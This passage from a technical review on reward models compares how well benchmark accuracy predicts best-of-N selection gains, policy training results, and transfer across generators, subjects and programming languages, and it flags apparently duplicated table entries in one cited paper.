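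A good ranking also doesn't show how large the gain will be. The five configurations that the 18-statistic version ranked highest gained 18 points on average, compared with 9 for a random five. But its largest prediction error was 11 points, which is more than the average gain.

For someone with only one or two generators, running the reward model and measuring the gain takes less work than fitting the predictor. Generating the answers took 6 to 12 minutes on one graphics processor, and scoring them took about 30. Zhang and Li estimate that fitting the predictor requires scoring about 19 configurations, so the evaluator breaks even only after the predictor has replaced the scoring of another 19.

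### Selection and training reward different properties

Frick and colleagues designed PPE to identify which reward models produce good language models when used in training, not to forecast selection gains. With each of nine reward models, they scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, paired the top answer with a lower-ranked one, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer the top one. They then collected 12,190 votes from people comparing the resulting models.

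PPE's headline correlation of 0.77 is with those votes. With only nine reward models, an ordinary 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Even that interval is too optimistic, because PPE looked at many metrics and subjects and highlighted the ones that worked best.

Some reward models that ranked correct answers well were poor for training. InternLM2-20B-Reward picked the correct answer from a pair 63% of the time, compared with 60% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Yet the language model trained with the 20B version had a rating of 1173, below the 1204 of the model trained with the 7B version, and the intervals around these ratings don't overlap. Four of the nine trained models were rated slightly below the model they started from, though within the margin of error. Part of the mismatch arises because the ratings come from voters, who may like an answer for its style as well as its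 correctness.

Malik and colleagues saw a similar split with a different training method. They used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly samples answers and makes high-reward ones more likely. Reward models with very low benchmark scores tended to give poor results. But among reward models closely matched to the generator, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about the same final performance.

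Performance after training dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models than the generator, for example when a reward model built on Llama Instruct was used to train a Tulu generator. It also dropped when the reward model had been trained on a different set of prompts. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the generator through training, although benchmark scores still correlated well with best-of-16 results. A plausible reason is that training keeps changing the generator, so the reward model has to score kinds of answers that were rare at the start, whereas best-of-N selection leaves the generator unchanged.

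The size of the score differences also matters in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) found that how well a reward model trains a generator depends on both its accuracy and the variance of its scores over the generator's answers to a prompt.

Suppose three answers have rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Basic policy-gradient training raises or lowers each answer's probability in proportion to its reward's difference from the average, here −1, 0 and +1. If the rewards are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the effect is a hundred times weaker, and a penalty for moving away from the original model can easily outweigh it. Best-of-3 returns the same answer in both cases. Some methods remove this difference in scale. Fanconi and colleagues, for instance, divide by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards before updating the generator.

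A reward model that is excellent for best-of-N selection may need rescaling before it can be used to train a model. Success in training is also weak evidence of a selection gain, since training with 17 reward models of varied quality produced only small differences when the reward models matched the generator.

### New generators, subjects and levels of difficulty

Every forecast so far is reliable only if the deployed system resembles the tested one. A change in how difficult the prompts are for the generator can be enough to make the forecast wrong. At N = 2, a reward model with a within-prompt AUC of 0.7 adds 10 points if the generator answers each prompt correctly half the time, but only 3.6 points if a better generator answers each correctly 90% of the time. The AUC may also change, because a stronger generator's mistakes can be harder to spot.

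In their revised paper, Fanconi and colleagues tested whether reward models transfer between subjects and model families. They used six reward models to rerank answers from one generator, Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on expert demonstrations. Three of the reward models used Llama3.1-8B and three used Qwen3-4B. Within each family, one was trained on GSM8K, one on MMLU-Pro and one on MedReason. They applied each reward model to all three test sets, and best-of-16 beat a random choice in all 18 combinations, by 1.9 to 13.0 points.

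Several entries in that table look suspicious. On GSM8K, the Llama reward models trained on GSM8K and on MedReason have the same gain, 12.1 points, and the two Qwen3 reward models both have 13.0. On MMLU-Pro, the reward models trained on MMLU-Pro and on MedReason also match, at 4.4 points for Llama and 1.9 for Qwen3. Four exact matches in the MedReason column are unlikely to be chance. The figures for reward models trained and tested on the same dataset may have been copied into that column by mistake.

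The paper's headline figures for transfer to a new subject, 12.1 and 13.0 points, are two of these entries. Without the four doubtful entries, the other 14 gains are still positive, and the largest on a new subject are about 10 points for Llama and 9 for Qwen3. The Qwen3 figure is also odd, because it comes from the reward model trained on grade-school arithmetic, which added far more on MMLU-Pro than the one trained on MMLU-Pro itself.

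Fanconi and colleagues give no intervals for these gains, and the smallest could easily be noise. The results also come from only one generator, so their consistent signs are weaker evidence than 18 independent successes would be. Still, none of the six reward models shared a backbone with that generator, and all of the credible entries were positive, which suggests that what the reward models learned was not tied to one model's style. It is less clear whether they are worth using, because majority voting, which needs no reward model, gained 15.6 points at N = 16 on GSM8K answers from the same fine-tuned generator.

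For code, Campos and colleagues found that a predictor can keep much of its apparent skill in a new programming language while becoming less useful for selection. They trained a probe on the internal states of gpt-oss-20b as it judged its own programs. Within one language, the probe's pooled AUC was 0.851 and its within-problem AUC was 0.772. On a different language, they fell to 0.704 and 0.609. At N = 2, these within-problem AUCs mean the probe would capture 54% of the headroom in the original language but only 22% in the new one.

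Another of their probes shows how misleading the pooled figure can be. It read the internal states of Qwen3-Coder-30B at the end of the problem description, before the model wrote any code. Its pooled AUC was 0.891, slightly higher than the 0.886 of a probe with access to the finished program. Its within-problem AUC was 0.514, about chance, so it couldn't choose between two programs for the same problem. It could still help decide which problems need extra testing, even in a new language, where its pooled AUC was 0.755.

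The probability that the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether a program was correct needed no training on labelled programs, and it transferred to the new language better than the trained probes did. Its pooled AUC fell by less than half a point for both models, while the probes lost 9 points for Qwen3-Coder and 17 for gpt-oss. For gpt-oss, no trained method was significantly better than that probability in the new language, so choosing a trained method for its results in the original language would have brought no significant gain.

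Viola's machine translation data include 55 cases in which an automatic metric appeared in consecutive years of an annual competition for the same language pair. In 39 of them, the regret from using the metric to choose a translation system for each type of text was higher in the second year. The metrics may not have become worse, because both the competing systems and the texts had changed. But a user who relied on the first year's figure would have underestimated the second year's regret about 70% of the time.
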